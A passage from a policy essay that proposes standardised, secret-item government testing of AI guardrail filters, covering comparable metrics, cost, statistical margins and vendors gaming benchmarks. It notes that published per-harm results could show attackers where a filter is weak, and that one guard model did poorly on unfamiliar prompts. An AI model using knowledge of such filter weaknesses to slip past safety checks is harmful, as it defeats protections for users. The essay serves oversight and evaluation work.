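
The law would have to define every figure, which the DSA failed to do. It could set a single false positive rate for all vendors so that their detection rates are comparable. For example, each vendor would report how much dangerous medication advice its filter catches, as a percentage, when set to flag 0.2% of harmless replies. Vendors would also have to give the date, product version and language for each figure.

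The US standards agency NIST already runs a similar test for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs it keeps private, so developers can't train on them. NIST then publishes the error rates. A guardrail vendor would likewise have to hand over a working copy of its filter, which companies that sell only a cloud service may resist. The vendor could also submit a better version than the one it sells, so someone would have to buy the ordinary product and compare the two.

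The cost of the test depends mostly on labelling. If 1,000 dangerous replies cost $20,000 to collect, a test that uses 1,000 for each of ten kinds of harm and replaces them twice a year would cost $400,000 a year, plus running costs. Split among 20 vendors, that is $20,000 each, about the same as one customer's acceptance test. Specialist material could cost more, as it would for the terrorism and child abuse detection tools that PUBLIC studied for Ofcom.

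A $20,000 fee would be trivial for a large cloud provider but might be a burden for a start-up. A university group that gives away a classifier probably wouldn't pay it, so the government would have to pay the fee for free products or leave them out. Leaving them out would deprive buyers of a useful baseline.

In a test with 1,000 dangerous replies, a detection rate of 98% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so ranking a product that scored 98.4% above one that scored 98.1% would mean very little. Publishing results for each kind of harm could show attackers where a product is weak. The tester could reduce that risk by giving the vendor a month to fix serious weaknesses before publication.

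The greatest risk is that vendors improve their scores without making their filters safer. Car makers are a clear example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by car insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned good ratings. The institute later ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating.

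Guardrail vendors could do the same with less effort. Qwen3Guard-8B's poor results on new prompts show that a high public score can be weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar text. Secret test items would stop vendors from memorising answers, but vendors could still neglect all harms the test does not cover. The tester could add some unannounced categories of harm to each test and publish items only after retiring them.

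Disclosure wouldn't compensate the insurer or the father, but it would make other rules easier to use. The FTC could compare an advertisement with the official result. A contract could require the filter to keep performing at its published score, and a court could see whether the filter that failed the father missed far more than its competitors did. The insurer would still have to test its own replies, because no national test would match its members' questions. A company too small to run such a test could at least use the published scores to avoid the worst filters.
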